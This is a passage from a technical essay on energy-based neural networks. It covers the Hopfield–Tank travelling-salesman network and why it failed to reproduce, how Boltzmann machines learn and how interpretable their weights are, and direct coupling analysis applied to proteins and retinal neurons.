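Their results for 30 cities were weaker. The network commonly found tours shorter than 7 and occasionally shorter than 6, compared with an average of 12.5 for random tours and 4.26 for the best known tour. When they made the units' response curve gradually steeper during the run, the network reached 5.07, still 19 per cent longer than the best known tour. They noted that the choice of constants seemed "more delicate" with 900 units than with 100.

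One of Hopfield and Tank's settings shows how much was hidden despite the readable weights. In the third penalty, n should be the number of cities, but they set it to 15 for a ten-city problem and described this as a way to adjust the resting point of the units. With n = 10, switching off one city in a valid tour would raise the third term by 100 and lower the fourth by 500 times the combined length of the two links to that city. If those links added up to more than 0.2, leaving the city out would lower the sum of the terms. One of the tours that Hopfield and Tank show has length 2.83, so two average links add up to 0.57, and the sum would fall if a typical city were left out. With n = 15, the penalty for dropping a city is 1,100, which is enough to prevent this fault in tours of this kind. Each weight still has the same meaning, but whether a valid tour is stable depends on how all the terms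 balance.

In a second experiment in the paper, Hopfield and Tank restricted the units to 0 and 1, so that the network jumped directly from one on-off state to another. It then found tours "little better than random". The restriction changed how the network reached a tour but left the energies of the possible tours the same.

### The failure to reproduce it

Wilson and Pawley (1988), in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, set out to apply the method to problems of realistic size. They began with 64 cities and could not find any constants that produced a valid tour. Smith (1999), in *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, recounts what happened when they went back to Hopfield and Tank's own ten cities and used the published constants. Of 100 runs,

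- 15 ended in valid tours, which were only slightly better than random ones;
- 45 froze in states that were not tours;
- 40 had not settled after 1,000 iterations.

When Wilson and Pawley placed the ten cities at random, only 8 per cent of runs gave valid tours. Many of the invalid ones visited a city twice in succession, which adds no distance. Wilson and Pawley tried penalising travel from a city to itself, along with several other changes, but none helped much. They concluded that Hopfield and Tank had been "very fortunate" in their few simulations.

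Chance can't explain the difference, because if the true success rate were 15 per cent, the probability of 16 or more valid tours in 20 runs would be less than one in a billion. The two groups must have been simulating different things. Smith points out that Hopfield and Tank did not say how they solved their differential equations on a computer or when they stopped each run. Atencia, Joya and Sandoval (2005), in *Two or three things that we (intend to) know*, also blame missing details for part of the discrepancy. They add that the criticism led many researchers to lose interest in Hopfield networks altogether.

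Others confirmed that the method was fragile. In *Traveling Salesman Heuristics and Embedding Dimension in the Hopfield Model*, Kahng found that about 85 per cent of attempts on random ten-city problems gave invalid results. The method is fragile mainly because the penalties and the distances compete. A large D favours short tours over valid ones, while setting D to zero gives valid but random tours. Experiments by Hegde and colleagues in 1988 showed that the range of workable constants narrows as the number of cities grows, and that D must shrink relative to C to keep the tours valid. Kahng, whose own experiments agreed, saw little hope that the network would find good tours for every input.

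Harold Szu defended the approach with a version that used on-off units and very different constants, but by Kahng's reading of his data, only 9.1 per cent of the results were valid, and the tours were worse than Hopfield and Tank's. Kahng did better with a modest change to the weights that favoured placing nearby cities next to each other in the tour. This version succeeded on almost 92 per cent of inputs and found better tours than the original, so the design could be made to work on most ten-city inputs. But Kahng tried eight such changes, all of which had seemed plausible or nearly so beforehand, and some made the network significantly worse.

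### The diagnosis

The most useful analysis, *A theoretical investigation into the performance of the Hopfield model* (Aiyer, Niranjan and Fallside, 1990), came from a group at Cambridge and examined the geometry of the weights. The states in which every row and every column adds up to 1 form a flat surface within the space of possible states, and all valid tours lie on it. With two cities, the four outputs on this surface must have the form t, 1 − t, 1 − t, t, so the surface is a line, and its two ends are the two possible orders. With ten cities, the surface has 81 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space.

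If D is zero, Hopfield and Tank's penalty weights make changes along this surface grow and changes that leave it die away. They multiply any change that preserves all the row and column totals by +1,000, a shift of activity from one row to another by −4,000, and a uniform rise across all units by −29,000. (These multipliers are called eigenvalues. Aiyer and colleagues call +1,000 degenerate because 81 directions share it.) In effect, the network projects its state onto the surface of valid totals. The distance term also acts in directions that leave the surface, so when D is large it can pull the state off again.

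This analysis leads to a remedy, which Smith gives in general form. A single term, γ/2 times the squared distance between the state and the surface, replaces all the separate penalties. If γ is large enough, the state has to stay on the surface. A small additional term then pushes it towards a corner, where every output is 0 or 1, and any corner of this surface is a valid tour. The designer no longer has to balance several constants.

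The remedy guarantees a tour, but not a short one, because the energy still has many local minima. Smith describes ways of escaping them, mostly by adding noise, and argues that by 1999 neural methods often matched other techniques and had an unfairly bad reputation. A survey she quotes had found them "not competitive" with the best alternatives. Six years later, Atencia and colleagues still considered it an open question whether Hopfield networks could do this kind of optimization at all. Smith seems right that the networks can be made to produce valid tours, but optimistic about how well they perform against other methods.

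Richard Durbin and David Willshaw published a rival method in 1987, the elastic net, which also descends an energy. It matched the best known tour of Hopfield and Tank's 30 cities in 1,000 iterations, so energy descent itself isn't to blame for the problems with Hopfield and Tank's method. The elastic net's variables are the positions of points on a stretchable ring, which gradually deforms until it passes through all the cities. The ring is a closed loop from the start, so the method doesn't need penalties to create one, though it works only for cities on a map.

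*An argument for abandoning the travelling salesman problem as a neural-network benchmark* (1996) makes the related point that failure on this problem does not mean failure at optimization in general. Atencia and colleagues give an example where the network does well, which is estimating the unknown parameters of a mechanical system such as a robot. There the energy is the squared error of a linear prediction. If the measurements are informative enough, this energy has a single minimum, so proving that the network settles also proves that it finds the best estimate. The travelling-salesman network had the same kind of proof, but it could settle in an enormous number of places.

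### Readable weights and unpredictable tours

In Wilson and Pawley's tests of the travelling-salesman network, 40 of 100 runs hadn't settled when they stopped counting. The theorem guarantees that the network eventually settles, but it sets no useful time limit. It also applies to the differential equation for an idealised circuit, whereas Wilson and Pawley simulated that equation in small discrete steps, using a standard approximation called Euler's method. The guarantee may not hold for such a simulation, because according to Atencia and colleagues, mathematicians have since proved that Euler's method can make a Hopfield network cycle forever.

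Amit and colleagues could predict that memory recall would fail near 0.138N, but nobody had a similar formula for the fraction of valid tours or for how it would fall as cities were added. Researchers discovered both by simulation. Behzad Kamgar-Parsi and colleagues later used the curvature of the energy function to derive the conditions under which a valid tour is stable, which showed that only a narrow range of constants would work. The energy function thus succeeded as a diagnostic tool, but only after the network had failed, although the necessary mathematics was available when the original network was built in 1985.

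Explaining the outputs took longest, although Hopfield and Tank had made a start. They read their network's intermediate states as rough plans, in which a city might be under consideration for position 6 or 7 while its neighbours were still undecided. *A fuzzy Hopfield–Tank traveling salesman problem model* (1999) turned this into a systematic method, using the surface approach of Aiyer and colleagues on up to 125 cities. At every step, the method averages each city's possible positions in the tour, weighted by the strength of its activity at each one, to extract a provisional tour. These tours pass through at least three phases. The cities are first ordered by their angle around the centre of the map, then along the map's longest axis. Finally, the tour resembles one made by always travelling to the nearest unvisited city, a simple rule that usually gives mediocre tours.

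This is a good explanation of what the network does and of the quality of its results, but it came from watching the network run. The energy function establishes only which tours are preferable and that each step lowers the energy. Predicting which tour a given start leads to requires knowing the basins of attraction, and in 2005 Atencia and colleagues knew of no usable way to calculate them from the weights.

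## Could the weights of a Boltzmann machine be read?

Hopfield and Tank knew what every weight in their travelling-salesman network meant because they had derived each one from the problem. A Boltzmann machine learns its weights through a learning rule, so researchers have to work out what the weights mean after training.

*A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) gives the parts of the network a meaning in principle. Each unit stands for a hypothesis about the input, and is 1 if the network currently accepts it and 0 if not. A positive weight between two units means that their hypotheses support each other, and the energy measures how badly the accepted hypotheses fit together. Hinton's Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), illustrates this with a line drawing of a cube. Some units represent lines on the page and others represent possible edges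 in three dimensions. With suitable weights, the network has two low-energy states, one for each way of seeing the cube. Hinton now says it was "outrageously optimistic" of him and Sejnowski to hope that a network starting with random weights would develop such units by itself if it saw enough images.

### Hidden units and the learning rule

The units that hold the data are called visible, and the rest are hidden. Hidden units let a network represent regularities that weights between visible units can't. Suppose three visible units show only 000, 011, 101 or 110, each equally often. Any two of them take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so no pair is correlated, and weights between them can't capture the pattern. Adding a hidden unit connected to all three lets the network represent it.

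Training tries to make the network, when it runs freely, produce visible patterns as often as they occur in the data. At temperature 1, the log probability of a visible pattern v is

ln P(v) = ln Σ e^(−E(v,h)) − ln Z  (summing over all hidden states h)

A small increase in the weight wᵢⱼ raises the first term in proportion to how often units i and j are both on while the visible units are fixed at v. It raises ln Z in proportion to how often they are both on when the network runs freely. This gives the learning rule

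Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the first frequency, averaged over the data, p′ᵢⱼ is the second, and ε sets the size of the step. Ackley and colleagues found it surprising that the rule needs only information about the two units concerned, since the best value for each weight depends on all the others. That dependence is bad news for anyone hoping to interpret weights one at a time.

The second frequency is harder to compute because it is an average over every state of the network. A network of 100 units has 1.3 × 10^30 states, so a computer that processed a billion billion states per second would need about 40,000 years to calculate one update exactly. Ackley and colleagues instead estimated both frequencies by sampling. They ran the noisy network at a high temperature, cooled it in stages, then counted how often each pair of units was on together. The network for their smallest test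 problem had only ten units, but it typically needed 110 learning cycles, each with 16 of these runs. Hinton explains that a network settles quickly while its weights are small but very slowly once they are large, so training slows down as the weights grow.

This test, called the 4-2-4 encoder, has two groups of four visible units. One unit is on in each group, in the same position in both. The groups are not directly connected, so two hidden units must transmit the position between them. In all 250 runs, the network learned a code that gave each of the four positions its own combination of hidden states.

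A person can read this code from the weights, but the code can differ between runs because there are 24 equally good ways to assign four codes to four positions. A hidden unit might stand for "position 1 or 3" in one run and "position 2 or 3" in the next. The weights within each visible group are harder to interpret. Two units inhibit each other most strongly when their codes are similar, so explaining one of these weights requires knowing the code. Ackley and colleagues thought large networks might need enough spare capacity that "no single unit or weight is essential".

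### The restricted machine and its shortcut

The restricted Boltzmann machine has weights only between visible and hidden units. Its energy is

E(v,h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cₐhₐ − Σ vᵢwᵢₐhₐ

where bᵢ and cₐ are biases, which make a visible unit i or a hidden unit a more or less likely to be on whatever the others do. Once the visible units are fixed, the hidden units no longer affect one another, so updating them all once, at the same time, is enough to reach equilibrium. This makes pᵢⱼ cheap to estimate. But Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, note that the exact cost of the free-running term still doubles with each unit added to the smaller layer.

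Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, avoids waiting for the free-running network to settle:

1. Set the visible units to a training example and update all the hidden units.
2. Update all the visible units from the hidden ones, which gives a "reconstruction" of the example.
3. Update the hidden units again.
4. Change each weight in proportion to how much more often its two units were on together in step 1 than in step 3.

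Contrastive divergence made the machines practical, but it only approximates the original learning rule. In *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025) warn that a machine trained this way can reach a high likelihood and still generate poor samples. This weakens Baiesi and Suweis's argument that explicit probabilities make Boltzmann machines transparent, because if training never reached equilibrium, the formula for the probabilities may not describe what the machine produces in a short run.

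### From weights to interactions

To find the probability of a visible pattern, one adds up the probabilities of that pattern with every possible hidden state. Each hidden unit is either 0 or 1 and contributes independently, so the sum becomes a product:

P(v) = (1/Z) · e^(Σ bᵢvᵢ) · Π [1 + e^(cₐ + Σ wᵢₐvᵢ)]  (multiplying over all hidden units a)

A hidden unit with bias c therefore adds K(x) = ln(1 + e^(c+x)) to the log probability, where x is the sum of its weights to the visible units that are on. Because K is curved, the effect of one pixel depends on which others are on. The interaction between two pixels with weights w₁ and w₂ is what they add together beyond what they add separately:

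K(w₁ + w₂) − K(w₁) − K(w₂) + K(0)

The three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting all the single and pairwise effects. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (di Sarra and Roudi, 2026) uses a formula that covers groups of any size.

Consider a hidden unit with a weight of 4 to each of three pixels in a short pen stroke. The formula gives these values for three choices of bias:

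| Bias | Effect of one pixel | Interaction of each pair | Interaction of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | +1.75 |
| −6 | 0.12 | 1.88 | 0 |
| −2 | 2.00 | 1.88 | −1.75 |

A picture of the hidden unit's weights would show the same three bright pixels whether its bias was −10 or −2. With a bias of −10, the unit usually stays off until all three pixels of the stroke are on, so it mostly represents a three-way interaction. With a bias of −2, a single pixel is usually enough to turn it on, and the three-way interaction has the opposite sign. A stroke of 30 pixels has about a billion interaction terms, one for every group of pixels in it. Other hidden units connected to the same pixels also contribute to each term.

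The exception is a machine with linear hidden units, which take any real value and respond in proportion to their input. Its pixels interact only in pairs, and the interaction between pixels i and j is Σ wᵢₐwⱼₐ. Apart from a scale factor, this is the Hebbian rule again, with each hidden unit's weights acting as a stored pattern. According to di Sarra and colleagues, only linear units guarantee that the interactions stop at pairs whatever the weights are.

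High-order interactions may often be too weak to matter. In experiments with small random weights, *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables* (2021) found that pairwise models described the machines very well. High-order terms were larger with stronger weights and with hidden units that were rarely on. Di Sarra and Roudi also conclude that machines with random, normally distributed weights rarely have strong high-order interactions, unless the hidden units are "exponential". Such units take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, and their average activity grows exponentially with their input. They also make any interaction easy to calculate, because each hidden unit contributes e^c times the product of (e^w − 1) over the pixels in the group.

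For ordinary hidden units, physicists have tried translating the whole machine into a model of directly interacting magnets. In lecture slides, Beatriz Seoane calls the restricted machine much more expressive than one without hidden units, then asks, "can we make it just as interpretable?" *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines* (2024), which she wrote with Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues, presents a mapping that includes interactions of every order. They tested it on samples from models with known interactions, including a chain of magnets with an added three-way interaction. The mapping is a good way to make a trained machine readable, but one reads interactions calculated from all the weights rather than the weights themselves.

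### What the digit pictures show

When people call Boltzmann machines interpretable, they usually have in mind evidence like the ten-unit machine in Baiesi and Suweis's Europhysics News article. The article shows one picture for each of the ten hidden units, with each pixel shaded according to its weight, and another picture for the visible biases. To generate a digit, the machine starts from the bias picture and adds the pictures of the hidden units that are on.

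The pictures represent this step exactly, so if the third hidden unit is on, it pushes every pixel by the amount shown. They don't show when the third unit comes on, which depends on its bias and on all the pixels. Nor do they show why the machine assigns one image a higher probability than another, which depends on the interactions above. The ten hidden units have only 1,024 joint states, so this machine's partition function could be calculated exactly. With 500 hidden units and the usual 784 pixels, that would be infeasible.

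Baiesi and Suweis say that interpretability improves if separately trained machines produce the same pictures, and cite work on proteins, but the digit pictures come from a single machine. Some disagreement between machines is guaranteed and harmless. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the probability of any image. Neither does reversing the sign of all of a hidden unit's weights and of its bias, then adding its original weights to the visible biases. After this change, a unit that drew a stroke when it was on erases the stroke instead. For ten hidden units, these changes give about 3.7 billion equivalent machines, although a computer could easily match them up.

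Linear hidden units have a worse problem. Suppose two of them have learned the patterns A and B. Replacing these with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 leaves every Σ wᵢₐwⱼₐ unchanged, so the blends fit the data as well as the pure patterns do. Bachtis and colleagues point out this freedom to rotate the weights, and often found that the learned patterns didn't align exactly with the true ones. Binary hidden units lack this freedom because K is curved, so their features can be better defined than those of linear units, but their interactions are more complicated.

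### Phase transitions during training

Theorists have had more success with the weight matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into patterns across all the visible units, each with a number for its strength. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner used these strengths to derive a phase diagram in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*.

Bachtis and colleagues followed the strengths during training. In a simplified case with two correlated patterns, the weights first grow exponentially along the sum of the patterns. When the strength in that direction passes a threshold, the machine's probability distribution splits into two clusters. The weights keep growing along the difference between the patterns, and when that strength also passes a threshold, each cluster splits again. So the machine learns a coarse division of the data before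 it learns the details.

For binary units, they calculated that the first split should occur at a strength of about 4, or slightly more if the units have biases. They compared this prediction with machines trained on handwritten digits, photographs of faces and human genomes, and resized the data to check that the transition sharpened as the number of visible units grew. The thresholds were 4.45 for the digits, 4 for the faces and 5.25 for the genomes. The agreement is good for a theory developed on artificial patterns, although the genome threshold is more than slightly above 4.

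In the genome data, the main clusters correspond to the continents people's ancestors came from, and early in training the two strongest directions matched the two directions in which the genomes vary most. The match faded as the machine learned better ways to encode the data, which Bachtis and colleagues call a limitation of current theory. They have an aggregate law for how learning begins and directions worth inspecting, but they can't explain what an individual hidden unit means in a fully trained machine.

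Their work also helps explain why training is so slow. Near each transition, the time the network needs to reach equilibrium rises sharply, so sampling is least reliable just when the machine is learning something new.

### From pretraining to plain backpropagation

The restricted machine became important as a way to prepare other networks. Backpropagation, the standard method for training multilayer networks, works out how much each weight contributed to an error by passing information backwards from the output. In the early 2000s, it worked poorly on deep, densely connected networks. In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained such networks one layer at a time. They trained a restricted machine on the data, used the states of its hidden units as data for a second machine, and so on. The resulting stack is called a deep belief network. The Nobel Committee for Physics writes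 that this pretraining found structures in images, such as corners, without any labels.

Researchers then added an output layer, ran the stack in one direction only, and adjusted all the weights by backpropagation. In 2009, Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used the method to beat existing systems at recognising fragments of speech, and by 2012 Google was using it on Android phones. The finished networks had no energy function and no longer used the symmetric connections. Backpropagation had also changed the weights, so anything physicists could prove about a restricted Boltzmann machine no longer applied to these networks.

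Deep Boltzmann machines, which *Learning Thermodynamics with Boltzmann Machines* (2016) calls the "natural multilayer extension" of the restricted machine, keep one energy function for all their layers. But neighbouring hidden layers affect each other, so a single update no longer brings the hidden units to equilibrium, and training again requires slow approximations. Meanwhile, researchers found simpler ways to choose starting weights. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from Hinton's group, won a major competition in 2012 after training by backpropagation without pretraining.

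In his lecture, Hinton calls Boltzmann machines "a wonderful romantic idea" but "just much too slow". He describes restricted Boltzmann machines as "historical enzymes", which helped researchers move to deep learning and then were no longer needed. He and Sejnowski were once sure they had discovered how the brain learns, and he still hopes that sleep will turn out to involve something like the subtraction in their learning rule. He lists successes in predicting film ratings and recognising speech, but none in interpretability.

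### Boltzmann machines in 2025 and 2026

Restricted Boltzmann machines are now mainly scientific tools and objects of study, although some engineers are building probabilistic chips that do the sampling in hardware. *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) trains them on magnets whose conflicting interactions leave many states with the same lowest energy. di Sarra and Roudi's 2026 paper examines which machines can learn high-order interactions, so there still seems to be much to understand about even this simple design.

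In their 2025 review, di Sarra and colleagues concede that modern deep networks often perform better, but recommend restricted Boltzmann machines because they perform reasonably well and are easier to inspect. Their examples include recordings of neurons, families of proteins and immune receptors. Researchers in these fields can compare a hidden unit with biological measurements, which is a much stronger test than checking whether its weights look like a pen stroke.

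## Where have an energy function's parameters revealed something true?

The best evidence that people can interpret an energy function's parameters comes from proteins. Physicists fitted an energy function to lists of related protein sequences and used its weights to predict which parts of the folded molecule touch. Most of the top predictions matched crystal structures, which the physicists had not used in the fit.

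### Working back from correlations to weights

Hopfield chose his weights and asked how the network would behave. The inverse problem is to find the weights that would produce an observed behaviour. Physicists call it the inverse Ising problem if each unit has two states and the inverse Potts problem if it has more, and they usually call the weights couplings.

Three units in a row show why the problem needs a model. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a coupling of 1, units 2 and 3 also have a coupling of 1, and units 1 and 3 have none. At temperature 1, the correlation between units 1 and 2, which is the average of s₁s₂, is tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the correlation between units 2 and 3 is the same. Since s₂² is always 1, s₁s₃ equals (s₁s₂)(s₂s₃), and in a chain these two factors vary independently. The correlation between units 1 and 3 is therefore tanh(1)², or about 0.58, although they have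 no coupling. A separate pair with a coupling of 0.5 would have a correlation of only 0.46, so anyone who ranked pairs by correlation would put the uncoupled pair above the coupled one.

Fitting the energy function corrects this by finding couplings whose Boltzmann distribution reproduces all three correlations at once. The fitted couplings are 1 for each of the two real links and 0 between the ends, because the real links already account for the correlation between the ends.

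One can also approximate the links quickly by inverting the correlation matrix and reversing the signs. For the chain, this correctly gives exactly 0 for the missing link, but it gives the wrong strength, 1.81, for each of the real ones.

Both methods can separate direct from indirect effects only among the recorded units. If unit 2 were missing from the data, the exact fit would give a coupling of 0.66 between units 1 and 3.

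### Which parts of a protein touch

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, folded into a particular shape. Different species carry different versions of the same protein. If two positions in the chain touch when it folds, a change at one can often offset a harmful change at the other, so the two tend to vary together across species. But two positions that don't touch can also be correlated if a series of contacts links them, like the indirect correlation above.

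Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*, tackled this with a method now called direct coupling analysis. They lined up thousands of related sequences so that each column held the same position in every protein. Each position then has 21 possible states, the 20 amino acids and a gap. The energy of a sequence A is

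E(A) = −Σ eᵢⱼ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) − Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of positions. Each eᵢⱼ is a table with one number for every combination of amino acids at positions i and j, and hᵢ lists the preferences of position i on its own. This is a Boltzmann machine with 21-state units and no hidden ones, and the fit follows the same learning rule.

The first test used 2,546 pairs of bacterial proteins, each consisting of a sensor and the regulator it activates. Raw correlations identified 32 pairs of positions that might connect the two proteins. Only nine had strong direct couplings, and 22 had clearly weak ones. Weigt and colleagues checked the results against a crystal structure of a similar pair of proteins bound together, which covered 408 pairs of positions. The ten with the strongest direct couplings all lay within 6 ångströms of each other, about the width of a few atoms. Ranking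 by raw correlation produced its first error at the second pair.

That fit took about four days of computing for 60 positions. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues, 2011) instead used the matrix inversion described above, which was at least a thousand times faster, and tested predictions for 131 protein families against 856 crystal structures. The test excluded pairs close together along the chain, since those touch anyway, and counted a pair as a contact if its nearest atoms were less than 8 ångströms apart. On average, 84 per cent of each family's top 20 pairs were real contacts. This figure is based on the structure in each family that best matched the predictions, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy, but the results for all 856 structures were similar.

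The advantage of direct coupling analysis over raw correlation is larger further down the list. Morcos and colleagues counted how many pairs one could accept before the share of real contacts fell below 70 per cent. The median was 52 pairs for direct coupling analysis and 5 for raw correlation.

Some of the apparent errors also reflected real interactions between copies of a protein. One protein in the test forms a ring of seven copies. The positions in three of its top 20 pairs were far apart within a single copy, but within 5 ångströms of each other across neighbouring copies. In an enzyme, the positions in one strongly coupled pair were more than 14 ångströms apart within one copy, but the first position on one copy and the second on another both touch the same manganese ion. Like the unrecorded unit 2 in the chain, the ion has no variable in the model, so the fit assigns a direct coupling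 to the two positions that interact through it.

### What the individual numbers mean

These results show that the couplings reveal which pairs interact. The individual numbers in the tables are much harder to interpret, partly because they can change without changing the model. For example, adding 5 to every entry of eᵢⱼ in which position i holds the amino acid alanine, and subtracting 5 from hᵢ(alanine), leaves every energy the same, because any sequence with alanine at position i gains 5 in one place and loses it in the other. A single entry therefore means nothing until someone fixes a convention. Both studies avoided the problem by ranking pairs by direct information, which these shifts don't change. It measures how much one position would reveal about the other if their coupling were the only thing connecting them.

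The data are also limited. A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs, each with 400 independent couplings, so about two million parameters must be estimated from perhaps a few thousand sequences. Morcos and colleagues stabilized the fit by mixing the measured frequencies with uniform ones in equal parts. In tests on two families, a roughly equal mixture predicted contacts best. The sizes of the couplings therefore depend on a setting that works well for contact prediction and on an approximation that gets strengths wrong even in a chain of three.

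The sequences are also not independent of one another. Two positions can vary together only because a whole branch of the family inherited both amino acids from one ancestor. Morcos and colleagues gave less weight to any sequence that was more than 80 per cent identical to others, which typically cut the effective number of sequences to between a third and a half of the total. This improved the predictions, but it corrects for near-duplicates and not for older shared ancestry.

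Finally, researchers have to choose the form of the energy function. Weigt and colleagues included only pairwise terms because three positions have 9,261 possible combinations of states, far too many to estimate from 2,546 examples. The absence of three-way terms in their model is therefore not evidence that proteins lack three-way interactions.

Artificial proteins offer a cleaner check because their true interactions are known. *Benchmarking inverse statistical approaches for protein structure and design* (2016) used model proteins that fold on a three-dimensional grid, and found that the inferred couplings have a clear quantitative meaning. Some favour the correct fold, and others discourage competing folds. A strong coupling can therefore reflect something true about a protein even when the two amino acids it links are not in contact.

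### Neurons in the retina

In 2006 Schneidman, Berry and colleagues applied the two-state version to nerve cells in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. They showed films of natural scenes to a salamander's retina, recorded 40 of its cells, and noted whether each cell fired in each 20-millisecond window. Most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated. Yet ten cells fired together several times a minute, which would happen about once every three weeks if the cells were independent.

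For a group of ten cells, the energy function uses 55 parameters (ten biases and 45 couplings) to describe 1,024 possible firing patterns, and the model captured about 90 per cent of the total correlation among the cells. One trio resembled the chain of three units. Cells A and B had a coupling of only −0.02, but both were strongly coupled to cell C (0.52 and 0.70), and their correlation was 0.11, higher than for most pairs in the retina. In another trio, two cells with a coupling of 0.13 showed no clear correlation because their links to a third cell cancelled out the effect of that coupling.

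The fit is impressive, but the study has nothing like a crystal structure to check the couplings against. Schneidman and colleagues did not compare the couplings with the retina's wiring, and they say that the model assumes nothing about what causes the correlations. Two cells that respond to the same patch of light could have a positive coupling without being connected.

The fit may also be less impressive than it looks. In *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008) showed that in small groups of N cells, the share of correlation that a pairwise model misses grows in proportion to N − 2, whatever the true interactions are. The model is therefore exact for two cells and stays accurate for a while as cells are added. A group is small in this sense when N is well below 1/p, where p is the average chance that a cell fires in one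 time window. The salamander cells fired between 0.3 and 4.5 times a second, which puts 1/p somewhere between 11 and 167. Ten cells is below that range, though perhaps not far below, so some of the good fit was probably guaranteed in advance.

Schneidman and colleagues had also extrapolated their results to about 200 cells and expected a network of that size to be very strongly ordered. Roudi and colleagues objected that, on the extrapolated curve, the network's entropy falls as cells are added, which is impossible.

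Even in larger groups of neurons, a good fit doesn't establish that the couplings are real. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) found that pairwise models also approximate random, strongly interacting networks surprisingly well. Recordings also miss most of the neurons that drive any recorded cell. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that common methods of inferring couplings between neurons typically produce systematic errors, though choosing more carefully which parameters to include reduces them. The retinal model is therefore better evidence for aggregate laws than for the meaning of individual parameters.

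### Hidden units that biologists recognise

Direct coupling analysis has no hidden units, so it can't show whether anyone can interpret the features a restricted Boltzmann machine learns. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2018) tested this on 20 protein families in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*. The Europhysics News article cites this paper, among other protein work, to support its claim that such machines are interpretable.

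One machine had 100 hidden units and learned from 8,062 versions of the Kunitz domain, a protein segment that typically blocks protein-cutting enzymes. One unit had its largest weights at positions 45 and 49, which touch in the folded structure, and these weights favoured opposite electric charges at the two positions. Another unit responded to positions 11 and 35, where most versions have a bond between two sulphur atoms. A third responded to the loop that binds to the enzyme trypsin. Several versions known to block trypsin gave this unit a large positive input, while versions known not to block it gave one near zero or negative.

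The most convincing test involved the WW domain, a short protein segment that binds to other proteins. Laboratory experiments had already sorted WW domains by what they bind to, and the inputs to two hidden units separated the same groups, except for two types that biologists also find hard to distinguish. Earlier mutation experiments had also shown that changing position 21 or 26 weakened binding to the first type of target, a particular change at position 24 strengthened it, and changing position 12 had no effect. One hidden unit's weights correctly indicate whether binding weakens, strengthens or stays the same at all four positions.

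It is harder to say how typical these units are. Tubiana and colleagues discussed five of the 100 Kunitz units in detail, chosen partly by comparison with the existing literature. They also published the weights of the other 95, and acknowledged that the biological significance of some features is unclear. One of the five mainly identified a cluster of closely related sequences, so it represents ancestry at least as much as function.

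Readability also took deliberate effort, because machines with the same form of energy function can differ greatly in how readable they are. Training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. For the WW domain, the penalty that gave the best predictions of unseen sequences still left most positions with nonzero weights. Tubiana and colleagues chose one about eight times stronger, which made the weights much sparser but slightly reduced predictive accuracy. Stronger penalties also made contact predictions worse. The follow-up study *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2019) examined how the learned features change with the number of hidden units and the sparsity of the weights.

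Even a sparse unit can be misread. In a test on artificial grid proteins, one unit favoured like charges at positions 1 and 26, which are far apart in the correct fold. These positions are neighbours in a competing fold, which the like charges help to prevent. Tubiana and colleagues could work this out because they knew every possible fold. With a real protein, someone might easily have taken the weight for an error or an undiscovered contact.

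### Why proteins were readable

The energy function was only part of the reason for this success. The model's variables also had a physical meaning before training: each represented a position in the protein, so a coupling between positions 45 and 49 could be interpreted as a relationship between two known places on the molecule. A coupling between two hidden units couldn't be interpreted this way because hidden units have no predefined meaning, and a coupling between two pixels would at best describe a pattern in handwriting.

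Researchers could also check the protein couplings against structures that biologists had spent decades determining. A wrong coupling usually linked two positions that were too far apart in the known structure. The retinal couplings refer to identifiable cells too, but researchers had no wiring diagram to check them against.

Contact prediction succeeded partly because it requires only a ranking of pairs, and that ranking remained useful despite a crude approximation, arbitrary conventions and heavy smoothing of the data. Showing that a particular coupling was 0.8 rather than 0.4 would have been much harder. Each position also touches only a few others, so there was a small set of strong couplings to find, whereas a Hebbian network that stores many random patterns has no such set.

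### More accurate and less readable models

According to the review *Foundation models in molecular biology*, the dominant approach to protein structure prediction was for some years to predict contacts by direct coupling analysis or similar methods and pass them to folding software. AlphaFold2, a deep network from Google DeepMind, then greatly improved accuracy, though it still takes aligned sequences as input. Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn by filling in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences, and can then predict contacts from a single sequence without an alignment. Direct coupling analysis is still used, and a software package for it, *adabmDCA 2.0*, appeared in 2025.

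In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues looked for couplings inside ESM-2. They replaced each amino acid in a protein with every alternative and recorded how the model's predictions changed at all the other positions. This produces tables of the same shape as eᵢⱼ, and applying the procedure to a Potts model returns its couplings exactly. Across 1,431 proteins, 80 per cent of the top-ranked long-range pairs from ESM-2 were contacts, compared with 67 per cent for a standard pairwise model.

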